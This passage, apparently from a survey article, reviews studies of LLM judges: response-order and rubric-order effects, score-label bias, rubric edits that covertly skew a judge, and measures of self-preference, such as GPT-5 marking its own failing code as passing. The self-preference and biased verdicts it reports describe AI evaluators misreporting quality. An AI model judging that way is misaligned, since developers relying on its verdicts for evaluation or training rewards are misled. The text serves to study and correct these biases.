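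However, the two versions of the rubric had only two affected pairs in common, and neither shared any with the prompt that had no rubric. We would expect this under the additive model, because order decides a verdict when a pair lies close to the border between the two answers, and a rubric moves that border. A pair with different first steps could be a close call for a judge with no definition of "same mechanism", but clear under a rubric where a different initiating event makes a different mechanism. Conversely, a pair with different middle steps could look the same at first glance, but become a close call when the judge has to decide whether the route is genuinely different.

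If this explanation is right, anyone who adds a rubric to fix a few order-dependent verdicts should swap the response order again on all the pairs, including those whose verdicts were stable before.

Seven changes per prompt are too few to rule out a real difference. A rubric that halved the rate could easily have gone unnoticed in a sample of about 125 pairs. The experiment shows that order affects the judge's verdicts, but not that the judge prefers whichever hypothesis comes first or second, because the verdicts "same" and "different" do not favour either one.

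### Crossing order with several rubrics

In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) had five open-weight judges evaluate LLMBar and 200 pairs from another benchmark. Each judge saw the pairs in both orders with each of three short rubrics, so the effect of order can be compared across rubrics. The standard rubric asked for the better or correct response. An "evidence-first" rubric told the judge to check facts and compliance before choosing, and a strict one said that any material error should make a response lose. In one pair, the user had asked for a password of eight characters and one response had ten. Under the strict rubric, that response should lose even if it is better in other ways.

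The judges had to choose a response and answered at a temperature of zero, so there was little noise. But the researchers wanted to predict when the majority of a panel would be wrong, so they combined the effects of all changes in order and rubric into one measure of sensitivity. They do not report a flip rate for each rubric.

Their statistical model could provide part of the answer. It has a separate term for each combination of order and rubric, which represents how far that combination shifts the judges toward or away from a given response. For the strict rubric, the average effect of position is the swapped-order term minus the original-order term. Comparing this with the same difference for the standard rubric would show whether strictness weakens a shared preference for one position. The comparison would miss flips that go equally often in both directions, because those cancel out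 in the average.

### How definite the question is

A rubric might help by giving the judge a more definite question. *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026), a study of files that give an AI agent the public views of a named expert, shows how much recent judges can differ when the question is vague. Four judges (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4) evaluated the agent's answers. Given an answer key, all four agreed that an agent with such a file had answered 20 out of 20 obscure questions correctly. But when asked which of two answers gave better advice, they preferred the agent with the file in 17% to 61% of comparisons, depending on the judge.

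This is disagreement between judges, not dependence on order, and the two tasks also differ in format. It suggests only that each judge's habits, which may include a preference for one position, affect its verdicts more when the question is vague.

The results of Feng and colleagues show that definite requirements do not always make verdicts stable. On the hard set, the average instability of the thirteen judges was 0.44 for questions that test precise instruction-following, where the user states explicit requirements. That is closer to the 0.49 for a category about staying on topic than to the 0.35 for mathematics. This is probably because one capable model wrote all six answers. If most of them meet the requirements, the judge has to decide on something else.

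### Why the results differ

| Test | Who wrote the criteria | Quality gap | Ties allowed | Change in dependence on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, hard set | the judge | small | yes | 16.1% lower |
| LLMBar, GPT-4 | the judge, plus general rules | clear | no | none visible |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, three weaker judges | the judge | mixed | yes | 11 to 34 points lower |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, GPT-4 | the judge | mixed | yes | 0.3 points lower |
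| Same or different mechanism, Claude Opus 4.6 | the researchers | set by the edits | no | none visible |

Verdicts became less dependent on response order only in tests that allowed ties. A plausible reason is that a rubric can make two responses tie, as the one with equal weights does in the wine-stain example. A judge that may declare a tie can then do so in both orders, which makes the verdict stable. If it must pick a winner, the rubric gives it no reason to prefer either response, so their order can determine its choice.

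The value of a reduction in order-dependent verdicts depends on what replaces them. Suppose a rubric makes ten previously unstable pairs stable. If the same response now wins in both orders, the evaluator has learned which response the judge prefers in each pair. If the judge now declares a tie in both orders, the evaluator may have gained nothing, because evaluators usually count contradictory verdicts as a tie anyway. The percentages for SAGE and Branch-Solve-Merge do not distinguish between these outcomes.

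Ties cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 could declare ties under Branch-Solve-Merge but gained almost nothing from the method. The strength of the judge probably matters too. A weak judge that names a winner directly may not apply the criteria at all, while a strong one is likely to consider accuracy or relevance without a reminder. If so, results from Llama-2 are weak evidence about current models.

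The results fit the missing-standard explanation, which predicts that criteria help more when responses are close in quality. Self-written criteria helped on SAGE's hard set, where answers are close, but not on LLMBar, where one response is clearly better. However, the comparison is weak because the tests used different judges and only one allowed ties. Testing the same judge and rubric on both of SAGE's sets would be more informative.

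Who writes the rubric may matter most. A judge that writes its own criteria adds no new information, so any benefit has to come from more consistent use of the information it already has. An expert can add something the judge lacks, such as the fact that a certain drug interaction matters more than a clear layout. Among the image judges in *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, human-guided rubrics worked better than the judges' own. No test in the table compares a judge with and without a rubric written by an expert for each prompt.

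The medical study by Zhu and colleagues comes closer to testing this, because its pairwise judge had the full rubric for each question. Very few of the judge's preferences held in both orders, but the study did not test the judge without the rubric, where its preferences might have been even less stable.

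## Order effects inside the rubric

A rubric is also a list, so the order of its items can affect the verdict. Swapping the two responses does not reveal this effect, because the rubric items stay in the same order.

In the wine-stain example, response A has the bleach warning and response B has the patch test. Suppose the judge gives a weight of 0.6 to whichever of these two items comes earlier in the rubric and 0.4 to the other. Its verdicts would be:

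| | Bleach warning comes earlier | Patch test comes earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Response A shown first | A wins | B wins |
| Response B shown first | A wins | B wins |

Under each version of the rubric, one response wins in both presentation orders, so the flip rate is zero. An evaluator who only swapped the responses would report a firm preference, even though that preference depends entirely on the order of the rubric's criteria. In the additive model, reordering the criteria changes the quality gap but not the position term, so swapping the responses cannot cancel the effect.

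Most measurements of such effects come from single-response scoring and bear on pairwise comparison only indirectly.

### Separating a score from its place

A rubric that describes every score, from "Score 1" to "Score 5", turns single-response scoring into a multiple-choice question. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that models answering such questions can favour an option's label as well as its position. Removing the labels reduced the bias, and the remaining bias varied between models and tasks.

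Position bias is hard to detect in ordinary scores. If the descriptions always run from 1 to 5 and a judge mostly picks the fourth, it may be scoring the responses on their merits or favouring the fourth position. Xu and colleagues separated these explanations by rotating the list. They used five ascending orders (1-2-3-4-5, then 2-3-4-5-1 and so on) and five descending ones, and each description kept its own number. Across the ten orders, every score appears exactly twice in each position. A judge that gives a response the same score in every order will therefore pick each position exactly 20% of the time, whatever that score is. Apart from chance, any departure from 20% must come from position.

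They tested six open-weight judges on answers from MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench, on short stories (HANNA) and on summaries of news articles (SummEval). The table shows how often each judge picked the first and last descriptions on the two datasets that have human ratings.

| Judge | SummEval, first | SummEval, last | HANNA, first | HANNA, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 26.4% | 18.9% |
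| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 21.6% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 17.4% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 21.3% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 13.9% | 29.3% |

Gemma-3-27B picked the last description of a summary's quality almost three times as often as the first. Its rate of choosing the last position was 11.4 percentage points above the baseline, so at least 11 in every 100 of its choices must have depended on position. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to neutral.

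The direction of each judge's bias was mostly stable across datasets, though Gemma-3-12B favoured the last position on SummEval and the first on Vicuna-Bench (23.1% against 19.0%). Bias did not consistently decrease with model size, since the larger Gemma was more biased than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-OSS was less biased than its smaller version.

Raising the temperature did not change the bias, and more reasoning had an uneven effect. For GPT-OSS-20B on HANNA, the test statistic for bias fell from 151 at low reasoning effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high. All three values are above the significance threshold of 9.49.

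Shortening the scale did not remove the bias either. When Gemma-3-27B had only two descriptions to choose from, its average bias was equivalent to picking one position about 59% of the time instead of 50%. For five of the six judges, the bias was smallest with three or five scores and largest with two or nine. The two-point scales were shortened from longer ones, so the result may not hold for items that an expert originally wrote as yes-or-no.

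### The order of the criteria

When a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria matters too. Xu and colleagues rotated the four SummEval criteria and the six HANNA criteria in the same way, without listing descriptions for each score. They ran a test for every judge and criterion, and the score depended on the criterion's position in 58 of 60 tests.

The score gap between a criterion's best and worst positions in the rubric averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest gap was 0.80, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. On HANNA, the same judge scored a story's engagement 0.52 points above its usual level when that criterion came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference among score descriptions but still had average gaps of 0.25 and 0.30, so a judge with little of one bias can still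 have the other.

One likely cause is that a judge's earlier scores influence its later ones, which *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) calls anchoring. When GPT-4 scored several attributes of a summary in one output, its scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. In the same study, GPT-3.5-Turbo's coherence scores agreed less with experts' scores when coherence was moved later in the sequence. The prompt that Xu and colleagues used may have made anchoring worse, because its output format had no explanation between scores.

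Asking about one criterion per prompt avoids order effects among criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, do this by default and note that it multiplies the number of requests but raises the cost far less. They also shuffle the answer options for each criterion, because the order of the options may still affect the score. Shuffling keeps position bias from consistently favoring the same option across a dataset, but any single score can still depend on the order used.

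### Changes in the top-ranked response

Shifts like these would matter little if they raised or lowered all responses' scores equally. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate responses to each prompt twice, once using each candidate's average score over the ten rotated orders of the score descriptions and once using ten repeats of the usual order, from 1 to 5. The top-ranked candidate differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. This affects anyone who generates several responses and keeps the best, or who uses rubric scores as training rewards.

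Some of these changes in the top candidate may be broken ties. A judge at a temperature of zero gives nearly the same whole number every time it sees the usual order, so two good candidates can easily share the top score. Averages over ten different orders are finer-grained and will usually separate them. That might help explain why the top candidate changed on 21% to 38% of prompts even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge. Xu and colleagues attribute this to variation on individual responses, which can change a ranking even when the judge favours no position on average. On either explanation, a narrow win under one fixed rubric order is unreliable.

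### Telling the judge to ignore the order

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect. Xu and colleagues tested this instruction and four other changes to the prompt. They fitted a statistical model in which the judge's choice depends on the content of the response, a general bias toward certain scores, and a bias toward certain positions. The table gives the strength of the position bias under each change, relative to the ordinary prompt.

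| Change to the prompt | Bias relative to the ordinary prompt |
|---|---|
| Same descriptions in prose instead of a list | 1.21 |
| Instruction to ignore the order of the options | 0.99 |
| Second scoring, after the judge sees the score it gave under the usual order | 0.94 |
| Step-by-step checking | 0.92 |
| Worked reference points at both ends of the scale | 0.66 |

The worked reference points helped most, perhaps because they gave the judge something to compare the response with besides the neighbouring descriptions. But the bias was still significant in 11 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, the same number as with the ordinary prompt. The experiment covered only the order of score descriptions, so it does not show whether any of these prompt changes would reduce the effect of criterion order. Xu and colleagues also tried averaging over several orders, which worked better than any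 of the prompt changes.

### Numbers and labels

The number attached to a description can also affect the score. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five judges score single responses with an ordinary rubric and then with altered ones. The altered rubrics listed the descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. The table shows the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, one of the study's four datasets.

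| Judge | Descending order | Random order | Letter grades | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |

Most of the changes were a single point. Some would probably have happened anyway, because a judge does not always repeat its score, even at a temperature of zero.

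Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, accounted for run-to-run variation in a similar experiment with newer judges. They reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst, converted the scores back, and compared the changes with those from rerunning the original rubric. On SummEval, gpt-oss-120B changed 29.5% of its scores after the reversal and 21.8% when the original rubric was rerun. Gemma-4-31B changed 19.2% after the reversal but only 2.3% on the rerun, so the reversal affected it far more than gpt-oss-120B. For gpt-5.4, the figures were 18.1% and 13.8%.

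Reversing the meanings of the rubric's numbers added to the ordinary variation in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, though by less than two points in four of them. Part of this effect may come from the position of the descriptions, because if the numbers stay in their usual order, the reversal also moves the best description from one end of the list to the other. The rotations used by Xu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity because each number keeps its description.

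Changing the order of the scores in a rubric can raise or lower a judge's agreement with human scores. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench rose from 0.567 to 0.584 with the descending order and to 0.595 with the random one. For Qwen3-8B, the random order lowered agreement on all four datasets. Li and colleagues recommend trying a descending order or letter grades and advise against a random order. Many of the differences behind this advice are only one or two hundredths, so it would be better to check each judge against human scores than to adopt a format because it worked for GPT-4o.

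More detailed criteria do not seem to reduce the effect of the scale on ratings. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna, rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as its length or whether it included negative numbers, moved about 20% of texts between the low, middle and high categories.

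Rounding explains some of this sensitivity. A text rated 0.3 out of 1 on a fine scale counts as low, but the nearest value on a three-point scale is the middle one. However, rounding affects prompts both with and without a rubric, and adding a detailed rubric changed the average sensitivity by less than one percentage point. Jo and colleagues had reasoned that a rubric should help if the instability came from vague criteria, but not if it came from how models turn judgments into numbers. Their result supports the second explanation.

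### Rewriting the rubric

People who maintain rubrics also reword them. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models several versions of the same scoring instructions and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Repeating one prompt unchanged gave 0.89, but across the rewordings the models averaged between 0.34 and 0.47. The rewordings were not perfectly equivalent, since people rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100, but human annotators who received them still reached 0.80.

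Other experiments found judges much less sensitive to presentation. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a judge applied the same six handwritten checks as a yes-or-no list, as one paragraph, and as six separate scores from 1 to 5. It passed 95.8% of the correct reports with the list, 97.9% with the paragraph and 95.8% with the separate scores, and it caught every flawed report in all three formats. The checks were specific and the flaws apparently easy to detect, so there were few borderline cases where the format could change the verdict.

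A judge can also fail by keeping the same verdict when the criterion changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and kept the responses the same. The verdicts should have reversed, but only 16.8% did for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites. If "advises seeing a doctor" becomes "advises against seeing a doctor", a response that never mentions doctors fails both. Still, the rates are low enough to suggest that the judge often based its verdict on something other than the criterion.

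*When Rubrics Backfire* (2026) reports the most worrying result for pairwise judgments. Natural-looking edits that kept the criteria the same left a judge's benchmark results intact but lowered its accuracy in a target domain by up to 27.9%. The errors were consistently in one direction, and models trained on the judge's preferences acquired the same bias. The edits changed the rubric's wording, so the result does not measure the effect of order. But it shows that evaluators need to test an edited rubric on labelled examples from the domain where the judge will be used, as well as on a standard benchmark.

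### What carries over to pairwise comparison

The findings on score order, criterion order and numbering all come from judges that scored one response at a time. They apply directly when an evaluator scores two responses separately and picks the one with the higher score. In that case it makes sense to use the same rubric order for both responses, because any shift common to both scores then cancels out.

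The selection rates for the first and last score descriptions apply less directly when the judge sees both responses and answers "A, B or tie", because that prompt usually has no list of such descriptions. If the judge has to score both responses before choosing, the prompt does include a list, and the bias may return.

Criterion order is more likely to matter in both formats, because a pairwise prompt with a rubric still lists the criteria, but the effect may not be the same size. If putting engagement first raises both responses' engagement scores by half a point, the comparison does not change. It changes only if one response gains more than the other, or if the judge gives more weight to whichever criterion comes first, as in the wine-stain example. A shift of 0.80 points in single-response scoring could therefore correspond to many changed pairwise verdicts or hardly any.

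The pairwise experiments by Ba and colleagues and by Byun and colleagues do not settle this, because their rubrics differed in more than item order.

A direct test would need four prompts per pair of responses, one for each combination of response order and criteria order, plus some exact repeats to measure noise. A judge that favored whichever response was in a particular position would show ordinary position bias. If its verdict changed only when the criteria were reordered, that would show an effect that swapping the responses misses.

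## Telling self-preference from a deserved win

A high win rate for its own responses doesn't prove that a judge is biased, since a strong model may deserve to win.

Comparing the judge's win rate with the true one doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a judge compares its own responses with another model's on 100 questions, and its own are truly better on 80. It picks its own 80 times, which looks perfectly fair. But it may have picked its own on 72 of the 80 questions it deserved to win and on 8 of the 20 it deserved to lose, so that 8 undeserved wins made up for 8 missed ones. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write this as a sum:

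**overall bias = share of losses × rate of picking its own worse response − share of wins × rate of missing its own better response**

Here that is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0. All the undeserved wins are in the first product, so several measures use only the cases where the judge's own response is worse.

### Tasks with a correct answer

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and coding tasks, where a program can check which response is correct. Eleven judges compared their own responses with those of seven other models. They saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The researchers then looked at the pairs with exactly one correct response and calculated, for each opponent:

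**overestimation rate on own responses = pairs where the judge picks its own wrong response ÷ all pairs where its own response is wrong and the other is right**

They call the average over the seven opponents "harmful self-preference propensity". For five of the judges, the table shows the share of their self-picks on the maths pairs that were correct, followed by this average.

| Judge | Self-picks that were correct, maths | Overestimation, maths | Overestimation, knowledge | Overestimation, coding |
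|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 29.5% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 81.2% | 63.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.5% | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.3% | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |

When strong models picked their own response, it mostly deserved to win. When their response was wrong, though, they tended to pick it more often than weak models picked theirs. This trend is clearer on maths and knowledge than on coding, and it has exceptions, such as Llama-3.3-70B on maths.

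The 86.2% for Qwen2.5-72B also rests on few cases. It averages rates of 100% against five opponents, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. One of the five has only one billion parameters and can't often have solved a problem that Qwen2.5-72B failed, yet each opponent counts equally in the average. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment, they had only 20 maths examples for this judge.

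A more basic weakness is that the measure selects exactly the questions the judge cannot answer. A judge that made an algebra mistake may make it again while checking the two responses, and would then approve the same wrong result from any model. A high overestimation rate could therefore mean that the judge evaluates hard questions poorly, rather than that it favors its own responses. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how the same judge treats other models' mistakes.

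### The self-preference ratio

Pombal and colleagues make that comparison by division:

**self-preference ratio = overestimation rate on the judge's own responses ÷ average overestimation rate on unrelated models' responses**

A ratio of 1 means the judge is as lenient with other models as with itself. The researchers leave models from the judge's own family out of the denominator, because a family preference would raise the denominator and hide some of the self-preference.

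The largest ratio comes from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, where the judge scored one response at a time and decided whether the code met each of 5,685 tests. GPT-5's code failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 as judge wrongly marked 128 of them as passed, a rate of 0.380. The average rate for ten unrelated models was 0.0188, so the ratio is about 20.

| Judge | Own failed tests passed | Others' failed tests passed | Difference | Ratio |
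|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 36.1 points | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 16.6 points | 5.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 15.7 points | 1.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 19.9 points | 1.34 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the same share of its own failed tests as GPT-5 did, but its ratio is only 1.71 because it was also lenient with other models. Llama 4 Maverick passed more than three quarters of its own failures but has the lowest ratio of the four, because it also passed 57.9% of other models' failures. At that rate, its ratio could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.579, or about 1.7, even if it passed every failure of its own. The limit for GPT-5 is about 53.

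A very low baseline can also make a small problem look large. A judge that passes 2% of its own failures and 0.1% of other models' has a ratio of 20, the same as GPT-5, though it makes only about two extra errors per hundred failures. When the baseline contains so few errors, the averaging method can also change the ratio. GPT-5 passed 252 of the 17,722 failed tests from the ten unrelated models, and pooling those tests instead of averaging the models' rates raises its ratio from 20 to about 27.

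GPT-5's difference of 36 points is the largest in the table, so its result is not just an effect of division. But it failed so few tests that the 128 wrongly marked as passed add only 2.3 percentage points to its score. A ratio should therefore appear with both rates, and preferably with the number of cases.

The ratio also doesn't account for how hard failures are to spot. A strong model's code tends to fail in subtle ways, so a strong judge's own failures are probably harder to spot than other models'. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests came from responses that the judges as a group found hard to assess, compared with 19% for the much weaker Gemma 3 4B. Pombal and colleagues therefore recalculated the ratio using only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. It fell from 19.1 to 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B, and from 6.2 to 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ratio against Claude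 Sonnet 4.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 13, but difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the effect.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues apply a similar control to side-by-side comparison. They take a pair in which the judge's own response lost, replace it with another model's losing response, and ask the judge again. The question and the better response stay the same, so the difficulty does too, but the judge no longer has its own response to favour.

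**excess preference = probability of picking its own losing response − probability of picking another model's losing response**

They repeated four earlier studies this way, including one by Chen and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference persisted when the losing response came from another model. In about half of the experiments, what was left after subtracting this share was no longer statistically significant.

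| Judge and task | Probability of picking its own wrong response | Excess over another model's wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, knowledge | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

(The first column differs from the earlier rates partly because it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts.)

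Larger models still showed more self-preference, so the warning about strong judges holds in a weaker form. Chen and colleagues had reported that judges overestimated themselves less when they reasoned before the verdict, with Qwen2.5-7B's rate on maths falling from 56.9% to 19.3%. But under the new control the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models often became more biased. The reasoning may mainly have helped judges to solve the question.

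This control is the most convincing of the measures so far, but two losing responses can still differ in how plausible they look. The researchers checked this by using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's, and then only replacements from models of similar ability. Both checks gave consistent but less precise results. If a replacement comes from the judge's own family, the subtraction also removes any family preference. The 89.6% figure is an average over mostly older models, such as Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o, and may not apply to newer ones, since GPT-5's ratio stayed well above 1 on tests that both models had failed.

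### Gold judgments

Most requests that need a rubric have no answer that a program can check. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, substitute "gold" judgments, which come from models with no stake in the comparison. Their measure, the DBG score, is the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

**DBG score = how often the judge prefers its own response − how often the gold judges prefer that response**

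The gold judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the researchers also compared their verdicts with human verdicts. If a judge prefers its own response in 70% of pairs and the gold judges prefer that response in 60%, the score is 0.10.

The score corrects for a strong model's deserved wins, but it can make an unreliable judge look biased. Suppose a model judges its own comparisons by picking at random, regardless of who wrote each response. It will choose itself about half the time. A weak model that deserves to win 20% of its comparisons would then score +0.30, while a strong model that deserves to win 80% would score −0.30.

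Something like the first case occurs. On the open-ended questions from *Beyond the Surface*, Roytburg and colleagues found that the small Qwen2.5-0.5B picked its own losing responses with a probability of 49.8%, and other models' losing responses just as often. But Gemma-2-9B picked its own losing responses with a probability of 43.5%, which was 22.9 points higher than for other models' losing responses, so some self-preference on open-ended tasks seems to be real.

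*Beyond the Surface* also assumes that a judge's self-preference is only weakly related to the gap in quality. Even where that holds, the same judge will get a higher self-preference score against an equally good model than against a much weaker one, because bias more easily changes the verdict when two responses are close in quality. Any preference the gold judges share, such as one for long responses, also becomes part of the definition of quality.

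### Pairs of equal quality

Yang and colleagues try to hold quality constant instead of correcting for it. Twenty models each answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every response from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. They treat two responses to the same question as equal in quality if their average scores differ by no more than 0.25. In one such pair, both responses recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it.

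Each model then judged its own response against the equal ones in both orders. The researchers counted a self-pick only if the judge chose its own response both times. As a baseline, they had the judge compare equal responses from two other models, designated one response as the target, and counted how often the judge chose it both times.

**self-preference = share of pairs where its own response wins in both orders − share of baseline pairs where the target wins in both orders**

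| Judge | Own response wins in both orders | Target wins in both orders | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the twenty models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. Quality had no clear relation to the bias. This is consistent with the finding about strong judges on maths problems, since an equal-quality pair has no wrong response to defend. The direction of the bias may also depend on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly disfavoured its own responses here, but as a judge on LiveCodeBench it passed 30% of its own failed tests, compared with 17% of unrelated models'.

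The researchers also gave each judge 100 pairs with a gap of at least 2.5 points, to test whether it could judge at all. Seven of the twenty judges picked the better response less than 80% of the time, and some did little better than chance. A near-zero result for such a judge doesn't show whether it is fair.

To test how equal the pairs are, human experts sorted 1,000 responses, deliberately chosen to be hard to separate, into groups of similar quality. They agreed with the automatic method on a respectable 79.8% of the resulting pairs. But the two scoring models' scores differed by more than 0.25 on about half of all responses, so many "equal" pairs must contain a real difference that the scores did not reflect. The main results held when the researchers made the threshold stricter or looser, though changing the threshold cannot correct an error that both scoring models share.

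The baseline also doesn't remove a judge's general tastes, such as a preference for a certain style, though the researchers expect it to. Each pair of other models' responses enters the baseline twice, once with each response as the target. If the judge picks the same response in both orders, one of the two entries counts as a win, whichever response it picked. The baseline is therefore half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever the judge's tastes, and subtracting it corrects for verdicts that change when the responses swap order but not for style. A judge that always prefers bulleted lists, and whose own responses have the most bullets, would score +0.5 even if it favored other models' lists just as much.

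### A statistical correction for quality

Regression allows responses of any quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 responses from nine models, had three trained people rate each one, and then had the same nine models score the responses with the same rubric. Their model of a judge's score is:

**judge's score = leniency + sensitivity × human score + self-preference + family preference + effect of the criterion + noise**

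The self-preference term applies only to the judge's own responses, and the family term only to responses from models in the same family. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a self-preference of 0.25, and people rate both its own response and another model's at 0.5. Ignoring the other terms, the judge gives the other model's response 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. A separate term accounts for leniency toward all responses, which keeps that leniency out of the self-preference estimate.

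The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B rated itself too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only about that large.

The main risk is error in the human scores. If they measure quality imperfectly, the regression removes only part of the real difference between models, and the rest ends up in the self-preference term. A strong model will then appear to favour itself, and a weak one to disfavour itself. All three raters gave the same rating 81% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was low, at 0.28 where 1 is perfect. The positive result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the negative one for Llama 3 8B fit this pattern, but GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured itself without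 being especially strong. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from unrelated models, so error in the human scores probably doesn't explain all of them.

### Recognition or familiarity

Two hypotheses might explain whatever self-preference is left. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) propose that a judge prefers its own text because it recognises it. They fine-tuned models to become better or worse at recognising their own summaries, and found that self-preference rose with this ability. They also fine-tuned models on other properties of the text to check that the training itself wasn't responsible.

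Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose familiarity instead. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so text that reads as the model expects has low perplexity. Judges tend to favour such text, and a model's own output is usually among the most predictable to it. On this account the judge needn't know who wrote the response, and it should like an equally predictable response from another model just as much. The researchers measured the bias with a standard from the study of fairness:

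**bias = P(judge picks the response, given that people prefer it and the judge wrote it) − P(judge picks the response, given that people prefer it and another model wrote it)**

This looks at deserved wins, whereas the overestimation rate looks at deserved losses. It relies on the human preferences being unbiased.

A judge may favour its own text because it recognises it or because it finds the text predictable. These hypotheses are hard to separate, because a model may recognise its text by how predictable it is. *Beyond the Surface* reports that the style of a response and the data used in a judge's later training both affect the size of the bias, which would fit either hypothesis.

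The recognition study may also have found less self-preference than it seemed. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the study's summaries, using GPT-5 to decide which summary in each pair was worse. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked their own losing summaries about half the time, but they picked other models' losing summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. The correlation with recognition might still be real, but in these cases the judges did not favour their own summaries.

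In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the models' own wording out of the comparison. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, and all ten then scored every selection, one at a time, on a seven-point scale. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models', but most of the other judges also scored Kimi's selections higher, so it largely deserved the win. After the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's severity, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, self-preference averaged 0.003 points.

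They take this as evidence that self-preference is largely measurement error. But both hypotheses predict the same result, because without the model's own wording a judge has little to recognise or find familiar. An average of zero can also result from biases in opposite directions, and the judges did vary considerably.

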